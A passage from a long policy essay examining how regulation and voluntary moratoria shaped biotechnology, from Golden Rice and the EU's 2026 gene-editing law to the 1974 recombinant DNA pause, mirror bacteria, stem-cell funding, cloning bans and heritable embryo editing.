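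If a company earns an extra $10 a hectare from a trait, it must sell enough seed for 3.5 million hectares to recover $35 million. That is about a tenth of the area planted with soybeans in the United States each year. Hawaii's papaya growers have only about a thousand hectares, so recovering the same amount from them would take 3,500 years. Public researchers did give Hawaii a virus-resistant papaya in 1998, but testing cost far less then.

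The GM crops that farmers grow fit this arithmetic. In 2019 soybeans, maize, cotton and oilseed rape covered 99 percent of the world's GM area, and nearly all of that area was planted with varieties engineered to tolerate a weedkiller, resist insects or both. Peltzman found the same shift towards big markets in American medicines after 1962. It is harder to attribute all of the shift in crops to the law, because large companies would have started with maize and soybeans anyway.

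### Golden Rice

Golden Rice had no sales from which to recover such costs. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, scientists working in Switzerland and Germany, made the first version in 1999 to combat vitamin A deficiency. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that this deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. Two inserted genes make the grain produce it too, which turns the grain yellow. The developers planned to give the technology away for humanitarian use, and in 2000 they partnered with the seed company Syngenta, partly for its experience with approval dossiers.

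The early rice had only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, compared with about 35 in the best later lines. Greenpeace objected that a two-year-old would have to eat 3 kilograms of it a day to get enough vitamin A, a figure that assumed the child had no other source. Syngenta's scientists reported a much richer version in 2005.

Breeders then had to move the new genes into varieties that farmers wanted. They do this by backcrossing, which means crossing the GM plant with a local variety, then repeatedly crossing the offspring with that variety until little of the GM parent remains except the new trait. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines first worked with a line called GR2-R. Protesters tore up one of the trial plots in 2013. In 2014 the institute reported that the resulting rice had yielded less than local varieties in trials, and it switched to another line,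 GR2E.

The Philippines approved Golden Rice as food in 2019 and in July 2021 became the first country to approve it for commercial growing. Farmers harvested their first sizeable crop in 2022. In April 2024, in a case brought by Greenpeace and the farmers' network MASIPAG, the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permits and ordered a halt until the developers could show that the rice was safe. The judges relied on the precautionary principle, the idea that serious but unproven risks can justify restrictions.

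### What did the delay cost?

Wesseler and Zilberman put the loss in India alone at about 1.4 million life years over roughly a decade. *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, in Scientific American, gives it as 1,424,000 since 2002. Both figures count lost years of healthy life rather than deaths. If every lost year came from the death of a small child who would otherwise have lived another 60 years, the total would be about 24,000 deaths, but the estimated loss also includes years lived with blindness and illness.

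The economists treated the Indian government as an investor deciding whether to act now or wait for information. The government knows the rice's benefits but fears some further cost, political or environmental, which it cannot yet measure. At an unknown future date it will learn whether the fear was justified. In a simplified form, let V be today's value of the benefits after the costs of distribution, G the feared cost, q the chance that the fear proves groundless, r the interest rate and h the chance per year that the answer arrives. Introducing the rice now is worth V − (1 − q)·G. Waiting, and going ahead only if the news is good, is worth q·V·h/(h + r). The government therefore prefers to wait when

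G > V · (1 − q·h/(h + r)) / (1 − q)

With even odds, an expected wait of ten years and interest at 5 percent, a government waits if the feared cost is more than 1.33 times the benefits. Wesseler and Zilberman used a fuller model to infer the feared cost from the fact that India had not introduced Golden Rice. They calculated that it must have been at least $199 million a year to justify waiting. Nobody observed this cost, which represents the weight that opposition must have had if officials reasoned this way.

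The life years come from the other half of the calculation, which estimates the health benefits that India would have had if farmers had adopted the rice along an S-shaped curve from 2002. If adoption reaches half its ceiling after five years, with a growth rate of 0.8 a year, a start in 2002 gives five years' worth of full benefits by 2012. Starting in 2008 instead gives less than half a year's worth, which cuts the estimate by about nine-tenths.

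Even without special rules, a Golden Rice worth planting seems more likely to have been ready around 2010 than in 2002. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, defend the 2002 date on the grounds that experienced breeders and genetic engineers had expected it. But regulators did not cause the low beta-carotene in the first version, and the richer rice wasn't published until 2005. Several more years of backcrossing and trials would still have followed.

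The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover argue that breeding problems held Golden Rice back more than activists did. In remarks to the British press that GMWatch reproduces, Stone said the rice was "still not ready" after 30 years of development. In *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth*, published by Washington University in St. Louis, he complains that estimates of the harm caused by delay overlook the Philippines, where the work was furthest along and relatively few children were deficient in vitamin A. Indian research published in 2017 also supports him. When breeders crossed a GR2-R line into Swarna, a popular local variety, the plants came out stunted and pale because the inserted DNA had landed in a gene that rice needs for normal growth. Farmers would have had no reason to grow that rice even if Indian officials had approved it immediately.

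Wesseler and Zilberman answer that the approval rules made the breeding problem worse. Each insertion of new DNA into a plant is called an event, and regulators approve events one at a time. Because each approval costs so much, developers pick a single event early and backcross it into every variety, instead of inserting the genes into many varieties at once and keeping the best. If the chosen event turns out badly, they have to start again. GR2-R did turn out badly, so this is a strong argument. Regulation is therefore responsible for some, but not all, of the years that Stone and Glover count as breeding, though nobody has measured how many.

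Approval would not have guaranteed the health benefits either. *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory* (Glover, Kim and Stone, 2020) points out that many of the families at risk don't grow rice, or are unlikely to plant the varieties that carry the trait. Stone and Glover based their view on interviews and surveys of more than 115 farmers in Nueva Ecija, a major rice-growing area. The project also still needed a company to produce seed in quantity, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*. There is also less nutritional evidence than before. Wesseler and Zilberman cite a study in which half a cup of the rice supplied about 60 percent of a Chinese child's recommended vitamin A, but the journal retracted the study in 2015 because the researchers could not document proper ethical approval and consent.

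The cause is much clearer for the Philippines since 2021. Farmers had a rice that grew and a permit to plant it, until a court revoked the permit in April 2024. If the rice works as intended, any benefit lost there since then is a result of the ruling. The law probably caused little loss before about 2010, but it did cause some between then and 2021. The figure of 1.4 million life years is better read as an estimate of what a working rice could have been worth to India than as a measurement of the harm done by regulation.

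### Gene editing and the law of 2026

Gene editing, a newer method that most often uses a tool called CRISPR, can change a plant's DNA at a chosen spot without adding foreign genes. Breeders had long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and EU law exempted the resulting plants from its GM rules. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover mutation techniques developed mainly since the law was adopted in 2001. An edited plant therefore needed full GM approval even if its DNA was identical to that of an exempt plant, and a laboratory may have no way to tell the two apart.

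The Commission concluded in 2021 that the old law did not suit such plants, and it proposed a new one in 2023. Parliament adopted it on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). Greece, one of the five countries behind the 1999 blockade, had changed sides. Dnews' *Η Σλοβακία δείχνει τον δρόμο για τα μεταλλαγμένα* reports that its governing party's members voted in favour.

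The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants whose changes could have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. An edit may replace or insert up to 20 letters of DNA, or delete any number. Each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may have no more than three edits. Breeders may also insert longer sequences from plants that could be crossed with the crop. A plant may have up to 20 changes in total per set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, which has six sets, may have 120.

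Category 1 plants are exempt from the GM rules. To sell one, a company applies to the European Food Safety Authority, which has 30 working days to check whether the plant qualifies. The Commission then has another 30 to prepare its decision. The total is about three months, compared with nearly five years for an ordinary GM crop. Seed must be labelled but food need not be, and organic farmers may not use the plants. Category 2 covers more complex edits and stays under the GM rules with some adjustments. Countries can still ban the growing of category 2 plants, but not category 1 plants.

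Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide can't enter category 1, however small the change. The old rules favoured those two traits by making everything else too expensive, while the new law opens the easy route to almost every other trait. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* lists low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize among products on sale or well advanced outside the EU. Golden Rice wouldn't benefit, because it contains genes from species that can't be crossed with rice. Edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no comparable route, according to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026).

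The law already faces court challenges. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported in September 2026 that Slovakia had asked the Court of Justice to review it. The organic farmers' association BIO AUSTRIA (2026) wants Austria, which voted against the law, to join the case. Eight GM-free companies and four farming associations have also sued in the EU's lower court, according to taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*. Their lawyer, Gerd Winter, argues that counting changed DNA letters is unscientific because a small edit can have a large effect. He also expects pollen to carry the new traits into the fields of farmers who promise GM-free food. Both objections concern category 1, so a win for the companies and associations could put the easier route at risk.

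The lawsuits do not automatically suspend the law, which entered into force on 16 July 2026. But the European Commission still has to write the detailed rules for applications, and the new system applies only from 17 July 2028, almost exactly ten years after the court put edited plants under the old GM rules. Edited plants remain under those rules until then.

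## Recombinant DNA: a moratorium that was lifted

Scientists first used the gene splicing behind GM crops in 1973, in bacteria. Within a year, some of the scientists who had developed it asked everyone in the field to stop part of the work. Researchers observed the halt, but it was short and covered less work than people often think, and formal rules soon replaced it. People who want AI companies to pause, or limits on editing human embryos, often cite this episode as proof that scientists can restrain themselves.

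Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different sources in a test tube. Restriction enzymes cut DNA at particular sequences, often leaving short single-stranded ends that stick to any other DNA cut the same way. A second enzyme seals the join. Researchers usually splice the foreign piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). One bacterium can become billions overnight, each carrying the new gene.

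Biologists used *E. coli* because they knew it well. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* calls it perhaps the best-understood species in the world, humans included. But its relatives live in the human intestine and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the fear that spliced genes could turn *E. coli* into a carrier of cancer. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had already postponed an experiment because of this fear. It would have put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*.

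### From the letter to Asilomar

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, on behalf of the US National Academy of Sciences (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The scientists asked researchers to weigh carefully, but not defer, experiments that would put ordinary animal genes into bacteria. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biology, to set up a committee to test the hazards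 and write guidelines.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first voluntary one in the history of science and says that everyone observed it, although many scientists protested.

The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists from around the world, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume if each experiment had containment to match its estimated risk, a principle set out in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). They agreed to defer a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, now wanted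 it to end without new restrictions. The lawyers may have helped to defeat his position by telling the scientists that they could be sued if someone fell ill.

### How the guidelines worked

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter, and they combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory following standard safety practices, to P4, a sealed building with airlocks and showers like those used for germ-warfare research. Biological containment relied on bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which already survived poorly in the gut. EK2 strains had further defects, so that no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the spliced DNA under natural conditions. EK3 strains were EK2 strains that had also passed tests in animals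 and people.

NIH wanted both because some cells of an EK2 strain could still preserve the new DNA after a spill. A millilitre of dense culture contains about a billion bacteria, of which about ten could do so. If ten litres escape, the number is about 100,000. The guidelines therefore barred most cultures larger than ten litres.

A researcher could often trade one barrier against the other. These were the requirements for cloning random pieces of an animal's DNA in *E. coli* K-12:

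| Source of the DNA | 1976 | From 1980, in most cases |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and other primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 | P1 with EK1 |
| Other mammals | P3 with EK2 | P1 with EK1 |
| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 | P1 with EK1 |

NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants. A university that broke them could lose its funding, but a company with no federal funding could ignore them, though most companies chose to comply. NIH still relies on its grants for enforcement. In August 2026 it published *Request for Comment*, a draft policy to replace the guidelines after nearly fifty years. The draft covers all biohazards and applies even to privately funded work at any institution that takes NIH money.

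### Cambridge decides for itself

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. In July 1976, two weeks after NIH issued its guidelines, the city council halted P3 and P4 work for three months, and it later extended the halt. The council gave the question to a board of residents that included a nun and a structural engineer. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months and then recommended allowing the research with a few extra precautions. The council agreed in February 1977.

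The halt again lasted seven months. The resulting ordinance went further than NIH could, because it bound everyone in the city, including companies. The biologist Tom Maniatis left for California during the dispute to continue cloning genes. But Cambridge later became one of the world's largest biotechnology centres, so the ordinance didn't keep the industry away.

### Why NIH relaxed the rules

The feared accidents did not happen, and the evidence increasingly suggested that they were unlikely. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that splicing foreign genes into the K-12 strain of *E. coli* would not turn it into an epidemic germ, because the strain lacked too many of the traits a gut pathogen needs. In the same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so most animal genes would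 not work in *E. coli*. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice in a P4 laboratory, and the mice did not catch the virus.

NIH loosened the guidelines from January 1979, and a year later it moved most work with E. coli K-12 to the lowest containment level. Members of Congress had introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none passed. That made the rules much easier to relax, because NIH could revise its own guidelines. Changing a statute would have required another vote, as changing the EU's rules on gene-edited plants did.

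### How late was engineered insulin?

The FDA approved the first drug made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, in October 1982, a little over eight years after the Berg letter. The biotechnology company Genentech and its partners had produced it in bacteria in August 1978. The drug company Eli Lilly spent most of the next four years on manufacturing and trials, so the laboratory rules mainly affected the first half of those eight years.

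The voluntary halt probably delayed recombinant insulin very little. Putting an animal gene into bacteria was not one of the two deferred types of experiment, although cautious laboratories may have avoided it. Fast methods for reading DNA did not appear until 1977, the year Genentech first got bacteria to make a human hormone.

The guidelines caused more trouble. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified one. Walter Gilbert's Harvard team needed a laboratory with the strictest containment level, P4, to clone the human insulin gene, and flew to Porton Down, a British military site, to use one. The attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Partly because of the rules, Genentech built its gene from chemicals instead of extracting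 it from human cells. This method avoided the strictest containment levels, and with it Genentech became the first to make human insulin in bacteria.

If the rules delayed recombinant insulin by the full 23 months between the letter and the guidelines, it would have arrived in late 1980 without them. A delay of several months seems more likely, but this is hard to check because Britain, the obvious comparison, adopted similar controls at about the same time. The harm to patients was probably also small, since most diabetics could already use insulin from pigs and cattle.

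### Can scientists pause themselves?

Scientists observed the recombinant DNA moratorium in 1974 under unusually favourable conditions. Few laboratories had the skills or materials. Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who helped to invent the method, supplied the plasmid that many of them wanted and asked recipients to accept limits on its use. Most American researchers in the field depended on NIH funding, and Britain's Medical Research Council told its scientists to comply. Nobody yet had a product to sell. The people asking for the halt were also those who stood to gain most from ignoring it, so their rivals had less reason to suspect their motives.

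Cheap, fast safety tests mattered at least as much. A researcher could feed altered bacteria to mice and have an answer within weeks, so the moratorium had a plausible way to end. A pause may be much easier to accept when people expect it to end within a year.

*Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article, notes that the meeting's wider lesson remains controversial. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons, human genetic engineering and the release of modified organisms into the environment. Europeans were still fighting over such releases decades later. Almost everyone who voted was a scientist, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. His criticism of who decided is fair, though the Cambridge residents, who had no stake in the research, reached much the same conclusion.

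### Mirror bacteria

A newer call for restraint, concerning mirror bacteria, goes further because it has no planned end. Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. Natural proteins use almost only left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse all of them. Nobody has made one. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) estimates that the ability to do so is at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates ten to thirty years.

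The danger is that a mirror bacterium might escape both immune systems and the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check, because they all recognise bacteria largely by molecular shape. Most antibiotics would not fit their targets in it either. In December 2024, 38 scientists in nine countries argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary.

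Several of them had once hoped to make mirror organisms themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis and supported its main findings. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* also cites a statement signed at a fiftieth-anniversary Asilomar meeting in 2025 and a recommendation from UNESCO's bioethics committee for a precautionary global moratorium. In *More tedium to call out*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson notes that Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who have long defended experiments that make viruses more dangerous, also reject mirror organisms.

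It is less clear whether everyone has stopped. Scientists writing in Think Global Health knew of nobody who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says that some laboratories have stated that they aim to build a working mirror cell. Those laboratories may have since dropped that aim.

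Few binding rules have followed. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against the research, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu. The clearest restriction is a condition on American funding, as in 1976. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to that category. An institution that breaks the policy can lose its current grants and up to five years of federal funding for the life sciences. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November.

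The policy has large gaps. A company that takes no federal money may carry on, and according to another footnote, stopping everyone in the United States would take a statute. Designing a mirror organism on a computer is generally still allowed. The policy also does not mention the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. Some scientists think nobody should build one, while others want it for making drugs. Work on it might count as "potential" gain-of-function research, which needs an outside review before it can receive federal money.

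Most of the current disagreement is about such intermediate steps. Mirror molecules resist breakdown in the body and could make long-lasting medicines, and the 38 scientists did not ask anyone to stop making them. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025), Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou builds mirror-image molecular systems, called for an effort to bridge "divergent views". The biochemist and drug-company founder Sven Klussmann, quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, said that "we should not restrict research too early". Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, doubts the danger. He told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would compete poorly, and he was unconvinced by a warning issued so far in advance. His view is supported to some extent by the fact that mirror bacteria could not digest many natural nutrients.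 The counterargument is that some nutrients have no handedness, and that a bacterium with no predators might survive on a poor diet.

Scientists would probably lose less by forgoing mirror bacteria than they did by pausing recombinant DNA work in 1974. Berg's colleagues gave up experiments that several groups were ready to start, in a field that soon produced valuable drugs. The WHO sees few benefits in mirror bacteria beyond cheaper mirror molecules, which chemists could probably make in other ways. The agreement so far is therefore weak evidence that scientists would give up something they badly wanted.

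But testing is much harder. Researchers can study how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but they can't safely make a mirror bacterium to see how it spreads. Kalra and colleagues warn that containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to rule out mirror life even if it suspects a rival of pursuing it, and to work especially closely with China. The American policy, issued eleven days before their report, also bans federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", and Huxiu names China as one of them.

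## Human embryos: limits on stem-cell research, cloning and gene editing

Recombinant DNA researchers followed American funding rules because most of them needed federal grants. Scientists who study human embryos could find money elsewhere, and when the United States withheld grants from some of their research, they fell behind for a few years and then largely caught up. Bans on cloning people and on editing the genes of future children have lasted much longer. But both techniques are still dangerous for the child, so it is hard to tell how much the law has added to scientists' reluctance to use them.

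### Federal money and stem cells

A human embryo a few days old contains cells that can turn into any of the body's 200 or so cell types. Biologists call these embryonic stem cells and hope to use them to treat diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's. Extracting them destroys the embryo. The extracted cells keep dividing in a dish, and the descendants of one embryo's cells are called a "line".

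Congress restricted research on human embryonic stem cells before anyone had isolated them. Since 1996 the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a clause that Congress attaches to the budget, has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Kearl's *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996* reproduces the text, which also covers cloned embryos. The amendment does not restrict privately funded research, and James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the cells in 1998 with money from the company Geron.

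In 1999 a government lawyer concluded that federal grants could pay for research on embryonic stem cells that someone else had extracted with private money. NIH invited applications in 2000, but President Clinton left office before it made any grants. In August 2001 President Bush allowed grants for research on existing stem-cell lines but not on newer ones. This policy gave the field its first federal money, and was restrictive only compared with what scientists had expected. The approved lines were a poor substitute for new ones because contact with mouse cells had contaminated most of them. Scientists with private money could use newer lines, but had to keep that work in a separate laboratory from their federally funded work.

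Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured what happened next. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted how often later papers cited them each year up to 2007, separating American papers from foreign ones. For comparison they used 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field also took off in 1998 from an American breakthrough, and no policy restricted it. Their full model adjusts for the age of each paper and how often it is usually cited, but in essence they estimated the ratio

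R = (S_US / S_other) / (I_US / I_other)

where S is the number of citations to the stem-cell papers and I the number to the RNA interference papers. Before 2001 the American shares of the two fields were similar, so R was close to 1. If Americans later wrote 100 papers on RNA interference for every 100 foreign ones, but only 41 on stem cells, R would be 0.41, a fall of 59 percent.

That was the estimated fall for 2002–03. The estimate for 2004–07 was 29 percent, and for 2007 alone the researchers could no longer distinguish the American figure from the foreign one.

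The decline started too early for the August policy to explain all of it. Papers take six months to a year to appear, yet American output was already 51 percent below the expected level in 2001. Furman and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze the grant applications.

The size of the American lag also depends on the comparison field. Compared with other stem-cell research, on animals or adult tissue, American work on human embryonic cells lagged significantly only in 2002 and 2003. The researchers distrust this comparison because a scientist who couldn't get money for human embryos might switch to mouse ones. But switching would have raised American output in the comparison field and made the gap look bigger. The gap may be smaller than in the comparison with RNA interference because the policy discouraged neighbouring research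 as well. Or the comparison with RNA interference may overstate the fall, since Americans led about two-thirds of that field's founding papers but only about a third of those on stem cells.

Private donors and foreign partners seem to have started the recovery. The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other institutions did not. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 and then showed no further effect. State governments promised large sums, but New Jersey, the first to award research grants, did so only in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

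Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on total American output. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and compared each group of countries' share with its share of related fields:

| Authors based in | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
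|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with tight rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem. Only 42 papers on the cells appeared in the first five years after Thomson's, so the worst years hardly affect the total of 1,847. Vakili and colleagues also found an early lag. They credit state money more for ending it, but in their data the states that funded research moved ahead of the others only around 2007. That timing fits a recovery that donors began and states later sustained.

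The difference is much larger in the bottom row of the table. Countries with tight rules, including Germany, Italy and Japan, had less than half the share of this research that they had in the other two fields. Some of their scientists may have disliked the work anyway, but the contrast with the United States suggests that banning research holds it back far more than banning one source of funding.

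The American policy also changed where research was done. Within the United States, research became concentrated in a few states, and California alone produced 30 percent of the American papers. When American scientists worked with foreigners, they chose partners in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as in countries with strict ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opportunity.

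In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed how to turn ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, and a year later he did the same with human cells. One of his aims was to avoid destroying embryos. His method made the dispute over new embryonic stem-cell lines much less important, though researchers still use both kinds of cell.

President Obama lifted the Bush limits in 2009, but the 1996 amendment remained. Scientific American's *A 1996 Federal Budget Amendment Darkens the Future* describes how a judge relied on the amendment in August 2010 to halt all federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research, until an appeals court suspended the order in September. In January 2026 the director of NIH said the agency would seek comment on reducing or replacing its reliance on embryonic stem cells, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration halts use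 of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research*.

### Cloning after Dolly

In February 1997 the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The scientists had removed the nucleus from a sheep's egg and fused the egg with a cell from another sheep's udder. They produced 277 fused eggs, put 29 of the resulting embryos into 13 ewes and got one lamb.

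Nobody had cloned a person, and few politicians wanted anyone to try. Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within weeks. Many countries made it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo:

| Country | Year of law | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1990 | 5 years |
| Japan | 2000 | 10 years |
| Britain | 2001 | 10 years |
| Australia | 2002 | 15 years |
| France | 2004 | 30 years |

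Germany had banned human cloning before Dolly the sheep was born, in a general law on embryos. Britain thought its 1990 law did the same, but in November 2001 a court held that the law defined an embryo by fertilisation and so did not cover clones. Parliament passed a new ban within three weeks. The United States has never passed a federal ban. The House of Representatives voted twice to outlaw all human cloning, including the cloning of embryos for research, but the Senate would not agree to so broad a ban. More than a dozen states have their own laws, and the FDA maintains that anyone who wants to clone a person needs its permission.

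Disagreement over research embryos also defeated a United Nations treaty on cloning. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a convention against cloning babies, a practice almost every government opposed. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the convention also ban cloning embryos for research. Britain, China and other countries that wanted the research refused. A committee voted 80 to 79 in November 2003 to postpone the question. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It asks countries to prohibit all human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain voted against it and continued to license research. A treaty limited to babies would probably have passed easily, so the failure is weak evidence of how governments felt about cloning people.

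No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious movement, claimed that one had been born, but it never allowed a DNA test.

Law can't be the main reason for the absence of cloned babies, at least in the early years. Scientists did not obtain stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013 (a Korean claim of 2004 was fraudulent), and an embryo that dies within days can't become a baby. Funding limits and rules on egg donation may have delayed that step, but no laboratory in a country with looser rules achieved it much sooner.

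Experiments on monkeys show that cloning a person would still be dangerous. In 2018 a team in Shanghai reported two healthy clones made from the cells of a foetus. The team also tried adult cells, which anyone copying a living person would need. It put 181 embryos made from these cells into 42 surrogate mothers, but only two monkeys were born, and both soon died. At similar success rates, a doctor trying to clone a person would need dozens of women to volunteer for pregnancies that would almost all fail, and would struggle to find them even where cloning was legal.

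Demand for cloning is small but real. Customers pay about $50,000 to clone a pet dog, and in 2001 an American father financed a Clonaid laboratory in the hope of cloning his dead son, until the FDA intervened. Most infertile couples can instead use donors or have a single sperm injected into an egg, which clinics have done since the early 1990s. Medical risk is the most convincing explanation for the absence of cloned children, so the laws have hardly been tested and won't be until cloning becomes much safer.

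### He Jiankui and the laws against editing

Gene editing reached the clinic much sooner. Most gene therapies change cells in one patient, but heritable editing changes an egg, a sperm or an embryo, so the child will carry the change in most or all of its cells and can pass it on. The editing tool may also cut DNA in the wrong place, or edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The girls did not need the edit to be born without HIV, since clinics could already remove the virus from sperm. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and one girl kept a working copy of the gene.

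China had forbidden pregnancies from edited embryos since 2003, but only in ministry guidelines with no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen therefore convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally. It found that he had forged ethics documents, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. China then changed its criminal code, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can go to prison for up to seven years.

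Prosecution did not prevent the births of the twins or of a third child in 2019, but the penalties may have deterred others. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos, first to protect against HIV and then to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he did not go ahead. Nobody has publicly claimed to have produced another edited baby since.

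The United States blocks trials of heritable embryo editing less directly, through the FDA's budget. A company that wants to test a treatment on people must apply to the FDA, and may normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. In December 2015 Congress added a clause to the budget, which Charlotte Lozier Institute's *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation* credits to Representative Robert Aderholt. The clause forbids the FDA to spend money even on acknowledging an application that involves heritable changes to an embryo. The law treats the application as never received, so the 30 days never begin. Congress has to renew the clause every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee restored it within weeks.

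The clause stops unsafe trials, but it would also stop a safe one, and it prevents the agency from reviewing the evidence that could tell them apart. Unlike the 1996 amendment, it also binds companies that take no federal money. But neither clause prevents a privately funded laboratory from editing embryos that it never implants, and some American companies now do this.

In 2025 three organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Their members mostly develop treatments for existing patients, so they would give up little, and a scandal over edited babies could damage their field. Berg's colleagues sacrificed more when they called for a moratorium in 1974, but the risks the three organisations cite are real.

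### Companies looking for a country

Fortune (2025) reports that 70 countries ban embryo editing or restrict its funding. If one permissive country is enough to defeat a ban, we would expect some of the companies founded to edit embryos to have moved to such a country.

| Company | Home | Where it planned to work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | California | possibly Honduras | closed in late 2025 |
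| Manhattan Genomics | New York | founders disagreed | dissolved |
| Preventive | San Francisco | considered the United Arab Emirates | research continuing |
| Origin Genomics | New York | United States only | research continuing |

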